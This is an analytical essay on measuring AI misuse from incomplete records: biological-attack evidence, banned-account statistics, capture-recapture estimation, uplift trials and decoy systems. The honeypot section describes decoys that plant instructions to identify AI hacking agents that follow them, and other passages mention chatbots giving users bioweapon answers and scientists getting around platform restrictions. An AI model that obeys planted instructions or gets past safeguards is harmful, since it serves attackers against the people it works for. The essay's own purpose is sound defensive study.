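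People easily overlook missing possibilities, even when nobody is hiding them. Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics used a diagram with seven groups of causes to estimate how often each would keep a car from starting. Other mechanics saw a version with three of the groups left out. They should have counted all of the missing cases under "other problems", but they increased that category by only half the right amount. People who weren't mechanics did worse. A reader of threat reports could make the same mistake by taking the categories in the reports for a complete list. Heuer recommends writing down what information is missing, considering what it might show and adjusting one's confidence to match.

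### Has AI materially aided a biological attack?

A biological attack uses a germ or a toxin to harm people. AI materially aids one if the attack would have failed, or done much less harm, without it. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of this. That doesn't show that nobody has tried, or that AI couldn't help someone who did.

The absence of reports is most informative about large attacks, because people would notice the deaths even if nobody learned how the attackers had prepared. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which carried an investigation by The New York Times, reported only a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small. An analyst can therefore rely on there having been no large attack, with or without AI. If, for illustration, authorities would recognise and announce 90% of large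 attacks, the upper limit is about three. The limit would be higher for diseases that already circulate naturally because, as Anthropic points out, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak.

A small poisoning could involve AI without anyone finding out. Investigators would have to recognise the poisoning, find records of the attacker's AI use and disclose them. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 20% and 50% (invented figures), only 5% of such cases would become public, and the upper limit would be 60. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports an October indictment for possessing a biological weapon and for possessing a toxin as a "restricted person". Neither charge depends on whether the accused used AI, so the case could end without anyone establishing whether he did.

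Even if every incident were reported, the absence of AI-aided cases would be weak evidence, because biological attacks are so rare. If "a few dozen" since 1970 means 40, the average is about 0.7 a year, or roughly three in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. If AI had materially aided one attack in four during those years, we would expect fewer than one such case, and there would be about a 49% chance of none. So the lack of known cases can't rule out that AI already materially aids a substantial share of attacks.

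#### Attempts and requests

People have probably already tried to use AI to make biological weapons. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician accused of plotting for Islamic State and trying to produce ricin, a plant toxin. An investigator said the suspect had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. This is evidence that he consulted AI in an attempt, but not evidence of uplift, because ordinary web pages might have helped him just as much. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 ricin-related plots and incidents. With that many plots, some plotters were bound to consult chatbots once they became common, whether or not the chatbots helped.

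The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) combines an arrest with tests in which experts got dangerous answers from chatbots. Its explanation refers to "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm". Counting the entry as an attack would confuse a laboratory-style test of capability and an alleged attempt with a completed crime.

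Requests to chatbots for help with biological weapons are much more common than known plots, and companies have not always made them public. On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make or use biological weapons and poisons, and had received detailed answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the surge in these requests to the summer of 2025, after OpenAI had upgraded the chatbot. None of the seven main case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 threat report was about biology, but that didn't mean people weren't asking about it. Many of these users may have been curious or testing the chatbot, and a request alone doesn't amount to an attempt.

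Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. If so, the earlier lack of company reports shows how little companies disclosed and is almost useless as evidence about what their users were doing.

#### Five ambiguous research projects

Anthropic's own report described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on dangerous viruses or toxins, work that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It judged that Claude's help in one of the virus projects had been limited and mostly clerical, and it did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent AI-assisted biological threat. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, still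 called the cases "several potential plots", though it noted that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. An analyst should not count the cases as attacks or confirmed attempts.

Innocent-looking requests might still be traces of a hidden state programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat to show that scientists may not know the real purpose of their work, and argues that open malice often marks an actor as unsophisticated. Taking that argument too far would repeat the mistake about Iraq, because suspicious and innocent-looking requests would both count as signs of danger. Anthropic partly avoids this by pointing to things it could observe, such as links to military institutions, hidden identities and attempts to get around its safeguards.

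Some of these signs are stronger evidence of a weapons programme than others. The scientists worked in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so they had to get around its restrictions to use Claude for anything, including vaccine research. Getting around the restrictions would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on its own. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One scientist's request to keep the descriptions of toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports is more suspicious, though a wish to protect unpublished results could also explain it. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, so outsiders can't check for other signs of a weapons programme.

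#### Capability without an attack

The lack of a known attack is also poor evidence that AI couldn't help with one. Experts hired by AI companies to test their models gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots helped with planning as well as repeating dangerous facts. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that instructions alone would be enough for a beginner, and compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch. He and others were more worried about people who already had technical skills.

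Anthropic found that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer give that assurance for its 2026 models, and it restricted them more tightly. Laboratory trials that compare people working with and without AI test capability more directly than a count of attacks does, because even a very capable model won't lead to any attacks if no one able to carry one out with it wants to.

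## Estimating totals and trends from incomplete reports

A trend can be easier to estimate than a total. If a company catches 5% of some kind of misuse every year, its yearly counts will rise and fall with the true number, even if nobody knows that the figure is 5%. But if the company starts to catch 10%, its count will double even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

### A year of banned accounts

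This problem affects Anthropic's year-long study of 832 banned accounts. Automated systems and investigators found the accounts, and Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to compare with the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They extracted 13,873 observations of techniques from written summaries of the accounts' activity.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of its points for threat (at most 35, according to Anthropic), the model's contribution and impact. Because the points are added rather than multiplied, an account can get a substantial score with no points in one category. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets points, and so does a beginner who produces an attack tool by accident. Guru and colleagues wanted to spot such cases early, and they warn that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

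The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose 22.6 points, from 33.5% in the first half-year to 56.1% in the second. If about half the accounts came from each half-year, the margin of error on that rise is about 7 points either way, so chance doesn't explain it.

Better detection might. In the first half-year the study had about 0.50 riskier accounts for every lower-risk one, and in the second about 1.28, so the odds rose about 2.5-fold. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times as good at finding riskier accounts, relative to the others, that alone would produce the whole change. In this invented example, users behave in exactly the same way in both half-years:

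| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier accounts that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lower-risk misuse accounts that exist | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Riskier accounts in the study | 100 (10%) | 250 (25%) |
| Lower-risk accounts in the study | 200 (10%) | 200 (10%) |
| Riskier share of the study | 33% | 56% |

A smaller gain would explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became 1.5 times better at finding riskier accounts relative to other accounts, it would have found a riskier share of about 46% in the second half-year with its earlier methods. With a twofold gain, that share would have been 39%. A fourfold gain would mean that the riskier share had actually fallen, to about 24%.

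The same thing could happen without better detection. Riskier accounts may have become more likely to leave enough detail for the study, or staff may have spent less time on routine cases. Scoring may also have changed, since the score is partly based on Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automated systems that flag harmful requests. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), adding 6 points to every score would produce the reported rise.

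Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but argue that behaviour also changed. Observations of "account discovery", in which an intruder looks for user accounts on a network, rose by 8.9%, and automated removal of data rose by 6.2%. Development of attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This looks like a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both half-years, which counts against investigators simply having recorded more about each account.

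But these figures aren't independent of the risk score, because hands-on work inside a network distinguished the highest-scoring accounts. A detector that got better at finding those accounts would raise both the figures and the scores. The changes in technique are also modest compared with a 2.5-fold change in odds, and Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques hardly changed over the year. Google and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported more automated attacks later in 2026, so some real shift is plausible, but the study can't show how large it was.

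Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. Neither a rising share of riskier accounts nor the size of the sample can show that. Mengesha and colleagues mention that Verizon's 2026 breach survey used 793 accounts from 11 months of the same project. If those accounts stayed in the final study, the twelfth month added only 39, compared with an earlier average of 72 a month, though this may only be because investigations take time.

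A later edition of the study would be harder to compare with this one. Anthropic has since used what it learned from the 832 accounts to adjust its detection systems to look for the highest-risk actors. Riskier accounts should therefore make up a larger share of those it catches, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

### What a company would have to publish

To let outsiders tell a real shift from better detection, a company would need to publish:

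- how many accounts it banned each month, and how many it left out of the study for lack of detail
- how it found the accounts at each risk level, and when it changed its detection or scoring
- what share scored medium or higher when it ran one unchanged detector and one unchanged scoring method over the whole year's records
- how many misusers its staff found in a random sample of accounts in each half-year, and how many of those its detectors had already caught
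- how much people used its models in each period.

The unchanged detector gives a fairly direct test. If the riskier share rises just as much among accounts that this detector would have caught, new detectors can't be the reason. Attackers may learn to avoid an unchanged detector, though, so the random sample is better evidence. It shows what share of riskier misusers and what share of lower-risk misusers the company normally catches, and whether either share has changed. But it requires a lot of reviewing when misuse is rare. If one account in 10,000 is misusing the model, staff would have to review 100,000 accounts to find about ten.

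Dividing counts of misuse by the amount of use gives a rate. Trout and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation actions and abuse reports rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. If OpenAI also put more effort into finding abuse, the true rate of abuse may have fallen further.

Trout and colleagues also built a broader index that combines accidents, attempted misuse and legal claims, using the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2023 to 2025, this index rose 3.8-fold while an index of AI use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two data series each time, and this rate fell in 44 of them. It rose sharply when only the companies' own figures remained, partly because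 data for 2023 were missing.

Leaving out each series in turn shows whether the result depends on any one of them, but it can't reveal a bias that most of them share. Trout and colleagues suspect that many incidents go unreported and that the unreported share is growing as AI becomes routine. That growth would lower the ratio even if AI were no safer.

### Estimating the cases on nobody's list

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals are in a population, including those they haven't seen. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (Berenberg and Bagrow, 2018) explains it briefly. A biologist catches some animals, tags them and lets them go, then later catches a second group. If many animals in the second group have tags, the first catch must have included a large share of the population. The method also works on lists of incidents.

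Suppose, with invented numbers, that one organisation lists 40 cases of misuse, another lists 25, and 10 cases are on both lists. The first organisation found 10 of the second's 25 cases, or 40%. If it found the same share of all cases, its 40 cases are 40% of the total:

total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The lists contain 55 different cases between them (40 + 25 − 10), so 45 cases are on neither.

The estimate is rough because so few cases appear on both lists. It would be 143 if 7 cases had been on both, and 71 if 14 had been. The simple formula is also biased for small samples. A corrected version that Berenberg and Bagrow use gives about 105, with a standard deviation of 24. The range within two standard deviations is about 56 to 153, and its low end is barely above the 55 cases already known.

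Even this range holds only under three conditions. The set of cases must stay the same while both organisations compile their lists. It must be possible to tell when two entries describe the same case. If two matches go unnoticed because the organisations gave the same group different names, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. Finally, cases on one list must be just as likely as any other cases to appear on the second list.

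### When the lists aren't independent

Companies that share leads break the last of these conditions. Suppose the first organisation passes on 20 of its 40 cases, chosen at random, and the second adds them all to its list. The second would have found 5 of them anyway, so its list grows from 25 to 40 and the overlap grows from 10 to 25. The formula now gives 40 × 40 / 25 = 64, although the true total is still 100.

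An analyst who knew which 20 cases the organisations had shared could correct this. Removing those cases from both lists leaves 20 on each, with 5 in common, which gives an estimate of 80. Adding the 20 back brings the total to 100 again. Outsiders seldom know enough to do this, and they didn't in the Russian espionage case.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such shared cases "precaptured" in *Recapture or Precapture?* and show how badly they can distort an estimate. They studied people in England with serious drug problems, using lists from treatment services, arrests and probation that together named 192,551 people. The lists overlap partly because the police and probation services refer people to treatment. Four statistical models that assumed different patterns of links between the lists all fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total were 288,000, 373,000, 404,000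 and 927,000.

The data could not show which model was right. The usual rule for choosing a model would have led to an estimate of 927,000, which experts considered infeasible. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third. That is sensible, but three sources were not enough for Jones and colleagues to settle the total. When they added a fourth list, of people in prison, the best-fitting model gave an estimate of 1.6 million.

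The same error can occur even if the two organisations never communicate. If some cases are easy to find and others are well hidden, both organisations will tend to find the easy ones, so the overlap will again be too large and the estimate too low.

Lists from two AI companies may also overlap too little, because each company mainly sees its own users. Suppose that, of 100 actors, 40 use only one company's models, 40 use only the other's and 20 use both. If each company independently catches half of the actors it can see, each will list 30, and 5 will appear on both lists. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 5 = 180, nearly twice the true number.

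When someone estimates total misuse by comparing two AI companies' lists, leads shared between the companies lower the estimate, while having separate customers raises it. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which covers deaths at work in Norway, cites the warning that two sources alone don't allow a direct test of whether they are independent. The person comparing the lists therefore may not know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

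Capture-recapture can only estimate the number of cases that its sources had some chance of finding. If another 200 cases involved open-weight models on private computers, and neither organisation could detect them, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 300.

### Six conditions from incomplete computer logs

Researchers can rarely check such an estimate against the truth. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, did so by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents on a test system that kept its own complete count. Two ordinary logs recorded the agents' actions. Partway through each run, Theodoro shut down the programs that forwarded both logs, then restarted them, so on average about 7% of actions appeared in neither log. A third source, the final state of the system, showed the lasting effects of many actions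 but missed those the agents had later undone.

Theodoro combined the two logs into one list and compared it with the final state. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 (90%) if the 23 runs Theodoro excluded for technical faults count as failures. Without the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The two logs had lost records in the same outage, so they overlapped too much, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average.

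Theodoro used this and four earlier studies with simulated losses to derive six conditions for trusting such an estimate. The studies were about agent logs, so the last column of this table is an analogy.

| Condition | How often the 95% interval was right when it didn't hold | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| No complete count is available (otherwise use that) | Not applicable | Holds: nobody has a complete register |
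| Records of the same event can be matched exactly | 40% in one test | Actors hide their identities, and companies give them different names |
| At least two lists cover every route in detail, and neither loses a batch of events together | 76% when no log covered one route in detail | No company's list covers privately run models |
| One source is of a different kind | 4% | Victims' complaints could serve for fraud, but hardly for quiet espionage |
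| That source sees what the other lists miss as well as it sees the rest | 19% when those losses were a fifth higher for actions it couldn't see | Careful actors may escape both companies and victims |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% | One police request can keep a whole group of cases private |

When the logs lost somewhat more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, most of the intervals were wrong, even though they were barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that an analyst has to check the conditions by examining how the records were produced, because the estimate won't reveal a problem. The live test used only one system, so the success rate may not carry over to others.

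Public lists of AI misuse fail several of these conditions. A company could meet more of them with its own records, because account numbers allow exact matching. If it built one of its two lists from a random review of accounts, the lists would also be independent by design.

Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, applied a more flexible version of the method to 1,562 recorded incidents between 2014 and 2025 in which migrants died. They grouped the sources into international bodies, governments, charities and news media, and their model allowed for journalists repeating official statements. They estimated that between 2,170 and 2,952 such incidents had occurred. The record included 53% to 72% of the incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths, because incidents with more deaths were more likely to be reported.

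One team compiled the whole record and may not have noted every source for every incident. The team's staffing and sources also changed over the years. Databases of AI misuse have the same weaknesses, and their sources overlap much less. More than one independent publisher reported only about a fifth of the attacks on the AI Hacking Incidents list.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Analysts can still combine weaker evidence when capture-recapture won't work. Mengesha and colleagues define a question in their SORT format, estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, and then compare how fast each has grown. They group the evidence for each estimate into four tiers.

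| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports for self-driving vehicles |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations, extended to other chatbots |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after errors in facial recognition |
| 4 | Abstain | The range spans more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), or the experts can't agree |

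An incident rate is only as reliable as the weaker of its two estimates, the number of incidents and the amount of use. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, so Mengesha and colleagues had a tier 1 count of harm, which rose from 537 incidents in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated from partial sources that the distance driven had grown from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 incidents per million miles. AI misuse has no comparable reporting system.

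To express doubt about an estimate, the analyst gives it an "uncertainty factor". A factor of 2 means a 95% range from half the estimate to twice the estimate. In the self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues used a factor of 2 for the number of conversations that went badly and 1.5 for the number in which users sought support. In their central estimates, the share that went badly fell by about 44%. With those factors, it could have fallen by as much as 82% or risen by as much as 73%.

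Their method gave a weight of 59% to growing use with a falling rate of harm, 10% to growing use with a rising rate, and 32% to "unclassifiable". These weights aren't ordinary probabilities, because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Without that adjustment, the same figures give about an 82% chance that the rate of harm fell. The result also depends on the chosen factors, and Mengesha and colleagues give no formula for them. A factor of 4 for harm would raise the "unclassifiable" weight to about 57%.

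The calculation treats errors in the harm and exposure estimates as independent, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. Errors in the number of conversations would therefore largely cancel out in the rate. The apparent fall in the rate depends mostly on how OpenAI graded its own models' replies. Mengesha and colleagues took about 60% of replies to be bad until July 2025 and about 8% by the end of that year. A larger uncertainty factor doesn't remove the dependence on one company's grading.

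### How one statement can swamp a count

Mengesha and colleagues also used the AI Incident Database to estimate a minimum number of self-harm cases. They had a language model find the matching entries and estimate how many instances of harm each one described. It found two entries for 2024, with an estimated two instances in total, and 12 entries for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025.

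Most of that jump came from two entries that each covered many people or chatbots. One was based on OpenAI's figure for how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which isn't a count of bad replies. The other was based on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. Three other entries described safety tests. Only six of the 12 entries described individual people who had harmed themselves or considered it.

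Six cases against two would still be an increase, but only weak evidence of a trend. If each case were equally likely to fall in either year, at least six of the eight would fall in 2025 about 14% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues' procedure is to abstain when either period has fewer than three matching entries, so they shouldn't have inferred a trend from this database. They nevertheless noted that its counts changed in the same direction as their main estimate.

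The number of entries for investment scams that used deepfakes rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, while the highest estimate of the number of victims rose from 1,101 to 970,166. Counting entries avoids such jumps but hides the size of each event. Kumar and colleagues give each malware campaign one record in their registry, however many victims it had, and warn readers that equal numbers of records don't mean equal numbers of people affected. Analysts should report statements about whole populations separately from individual incidents.

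Mengesha and colleagues then examined the FBI's data on the scams, in which complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, roughly 1.5-fold. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI had no matching figure for 2024. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to the authorities or a consumer body, so the true number of victims could be about 20 times the number of complaints. Underreporting wouldn't affect the trend if that share stayed the same, but a rise in the share from 4% to 6% would explain almost the whole increase.

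Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempted scams were growing faster than losses, but they labeled the trend unclassifiable because they had no count of attempts.

### When to give a number, a range or nothing

The choice should depend on what the evidence covers and how large its errors could be.

| Evidence | What to give |
|---|---|
| A complete count of a defined group, or a random sample from it | A number, with a margin of error if it comes from a sample |
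| Partial sources whose main errors have plausible limits | A range, if the top is no more than 100 times the bottom |
| A wider range, or actors whom no source could detect and whose number nothing else limits | No total, only the known cases as a minimum, after removing duplicates |

In the earlier example of 20 public cases, the total could be from 40 to 2,000. That 50-fold range is worth giving if the analyst has good reasons for both ends. If the share of cases that become public could be as low as one in 500, the top of the range rises to 10,000, which is 250 times the bottom, and the analyst should give only the 20 known cases. The 100-fold cutoff is a convention. A bank can use the wider range if it would take the same precautions against 40 cases as against 10,000, but even a tenfold range may be useless for setting a fraud budget.

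Before reporting the direction of a trend, an analyst should work out how much detection or reporting would have to change to produce it, and should report the direction only if a change that large is implausible. A 2.5-fold change would be enough to produce the trend in the 832 accounts. Anthropic may know whether its detection and selection changed that much, but outsiders don't. They can say only that riskier accounts made up a larger share of the accounts Anthropic studied, not of all misuse.

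## Evidence that does not depend on incidents being reported

The estimates so far all start from lists of known cases. Researchers can also test what AI models help people do, count harm to victims whatever caused it, set traps for attackers and read what criminals write to each other. None of these methods requires anyone to report an incident of AI misuse. They have gaps too, but not always the same gaps as company threat reports.

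### Capability tests and uplift trials

Capability tests measure what a model can do under conditions the testers choose. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step network break-in without human help. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe this result and repeat the institute's warning that the simulated networks were small and weakly defended. The test shows that such attacks were possible by that date, at least against easy targets, but not that any criminal had tried one.

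An uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each result came from. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

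The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% range for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter, raised it to about 2.6 times what it was without AI, or had any effect in between.

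The secondary results look slightly better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that chance could just about explain. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a gap that is harder to explain by chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at this task, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four tasks. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

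Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect if AI had tripled the odds of success, and a 36% chance if AI had doubled them. It would therefore miss a tripling 27% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would correctly find none about 95% of the time. Because the trial's main result was that it detected no effect, the likelihood ratio for a tripling against no effect is 0.27 / 0.95, or about 0.28. An analyst who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a tripling at about 22%. The same calculation for a doubling gives about 40%, so the trial is only weak evidence against a doubling.

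These results cover mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the study ended. A null result for these models doesn't show that the same is true of 2026 models, about which Anthropic itself is less reassuring.

The users may change as well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. More practice might help people get more out of the same model, although the heaviest users in the trial did no better at growing cells. Trained scientists might also gain more than novices because they can tell a good answer from a bad one. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial would be most useful as a baseline if someone repeated it with current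 models.

Evidence about what people can do with AI can help explain why few incidents are known. If novices with AI rarely finished even the core tasks in 2025, we would expect few AI-aided biological attacks by novices that year, however good detection was. Applying the same explanation to late 2026 would require newer trials.

### Phishing counts and other victim statistics

Victim statistics count harm, or attempted harm, regardless of the tools the attacker used. They can therefore include attacks by people who run AI models privately, where no AI company can see what they do.

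Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, used such figures to question fears about phishing, the practice of tricking people with fake messages. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT's release in November 2022 might have been expected to cause a surge. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. The numbers then seemed to hold steady.

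Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably wasn't what had limited phishing. If the loss of free domains cut attacks so sharply, phishers were short of domains, and a better writing tool wouldn't have helped much. They also mention that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI, or may not want fluent emails. They cite Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that scammers deliberately make their emails easy to recognize as scams so that only the most susceptible people reply.

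The figures are good evidence against the claim that chatbots would quickly cause a huge increase in the number of attacks, but much weaker evidence about how much attackers use chatbots. Lukošiūtė and Swanda write that observed adoption by threat actors remained low, but criminals could have replaced human writers with chatbots without sending any more messages. As a hypothetical example, if phishers sent a million emails every year, and chatbots wrote none of them in one year and 300,000 in the next, a count of phishing emails would be the same in both years.

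More persuasive phishing emails could also do more damage without any increase in their number. According to Lim's CSIS analysis, Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. If that ratio held everywhere and AI wrote 10% of all phishing emails, the same number of emails would get 35% more clicks. A count of clicks or losses might show the change, but complaints might fall if victims took longer to realise what had happened.

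These phishing figures end in 2024, so they can't show the effect of later models. The FBI's 2025 count of complaints that mention AI measures AI misuse more directly, but it covers every kind of online crime. The 2026 count will allow the first year-to-year comparison, though part of any rise could come from victims becoming more likely to suspect AI.

It helps to work out how large an effect must be to show up in a count. If phishing complaints normally vary by 10% from year to year (an invented figure), a flat count is strong evidence against a doubling but almost no evidence against a 5% rise. Victim statistics are therefore most useful for ruling out very large effects on total harm.

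Lukošiūtė and Swanda use research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an AI system, to argue that people may never use a dangerous technique that works in a laboratory. A 2013 paper on the subject has over 18,000 citations, yet they know of no documented case in which criminals used the mathematical methods from this research to cause harm. Their point is fair, but the example relies on a lack of documented cases, and such attacks might be hard to recognise.

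### Decoys that attract AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that defenders put online to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so every visit is suspicious. The operator can record every visit, so an attack enters the data even if no victim complains and no AI company notices.

The research group Palisade set up decoy systems at 10 internet addresses to catch AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) reports that the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks in about three months. The decoys displayed instructions that an AI agent might follow but that ordinary attack software would ignore. Eight visitors followed them, and Reworr and Volkov called these potential AI agents. They also looked at reply times, since people need longer than AI models to read and respond. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds, so they suspected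 it was a person following the instructions.

By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed agents that had passed both tests. In early 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues found the same numbers of potential and confirmed agents among more than 21 million attempts.

*Hunting for AI Hackers*, an essay on the early results, puts the AI share of attacks at about 0.0001% and concludes that AI agents were not yet a significant force. That percentage makes AI attackers look rarer than they were because it counts attempts, not attackers. A single address in Palisade's data made 156,368 attempts, probably using simple software to guess passwords. The 14 potential agents came from only seven addresses, two of which accounted for eight of the agents, so a few people could have been behind all 14. The share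 of attackers who used AI would be more informative and is probably much higher.

Reworr and Volkov also point out that the decoys received only a narrow slice of internet traffic and would not attract attackers who pick valuable targets. The decoys could detect only AI agents that acted on their own, so a hacker who asked a chatbot for advice would look like any other hacker.

The count of potential agents didn't grow in early 2026, but the actual number could have, because the detector may have become less sensitive. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note in *Say Shibboleth* that AI agents are getting better at rejecting planted instructions and that some can recognise decoys. An operator could check the detector's sensitivity by regularly sending its own test agents, built on current models, against the decoys and recording the share detected.

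Amazon runs a far larger network, called MadPot, with tens of thousands of decoys. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a visitor that quickly understood tools it could not have seen before and took 94 actions without a syntax error. Amazon had "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent, but accepted that a carefully written script could be as fast. This single case is evidence that such attacks happen, but it can't show how common they are.

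Amazon also recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, a ninefold increase, while attempts against other technologies rose by 80%. This doesn't show that AI-run attacks grew, because ordinary scripts can also attack AI software. Even the trend in attacks on AI software is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the decoys posed as AI software in each quarter.

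Smaller projects have the same ambiguity. In 2025, the security firm GreyNoise set up decoys that posed as servers connecting AI models to outside tools. It saw no attacks designed for such servers, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). A similar decoy ran from May to July 2026. OffSeq, a site that collects security reports, says that about 1,000 sources reached the decoy and 24 exploited it, and that use of its tools rose from 39 times in May to 877 by mid-July. Interest in these servers had probably grown, but the decoys weren't identical, and one or two busy visitors could account for much of the rise. *InferD* (2026) covers eight weeks of results from a single decoy AI server over the same months. A substantial share of the server's visitors were known services that scan the whole internet, and the study draws no conclusion about attacks in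 general.

Decoys can also show that criminals want access to AI. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a decoy that contained fake passwords for cloud accounts. Over six days, one operator took 53 sets and tried them on an Amazon AI service within seconds. The decoy recorded the theft but couldn't show its purpose, which may have been to commit crimes with the models, to resell the access or just to avoid paying.

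### What criminals write to each other

Forums and leaked chats can reveal AI use that neither victims nor AI companies notice. They can also show criminals trying AI and giving up on it, which incident databases almost never record.

Lim cites several pieces of evidence that do not depend on incident reports. Internal chats leaked from the ransomware group Black Basta show members routinely discussing ChatGPT for drafting phishing messages. Sellers on dark web forums claim that their tools can support a whole phishing campaign, and one product that generates malicious code costs as little as $300. But Lim found that the output of such tools often contains serious errors and is worse than advertised. Two ransomware programs share encryption flaws that come from the same AI-generated templates.

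An advert shows only that a seller hopes to find buyers. The leaked chats are better evidence of use, because the members had no outside audience to impress, but they cover only one group. The shared flaws show that AI-written code ended up in finished malware. We can't estimate what share of criminals use AI from any of these traces. Part of Lim's analysis also relies on security companies' reports.

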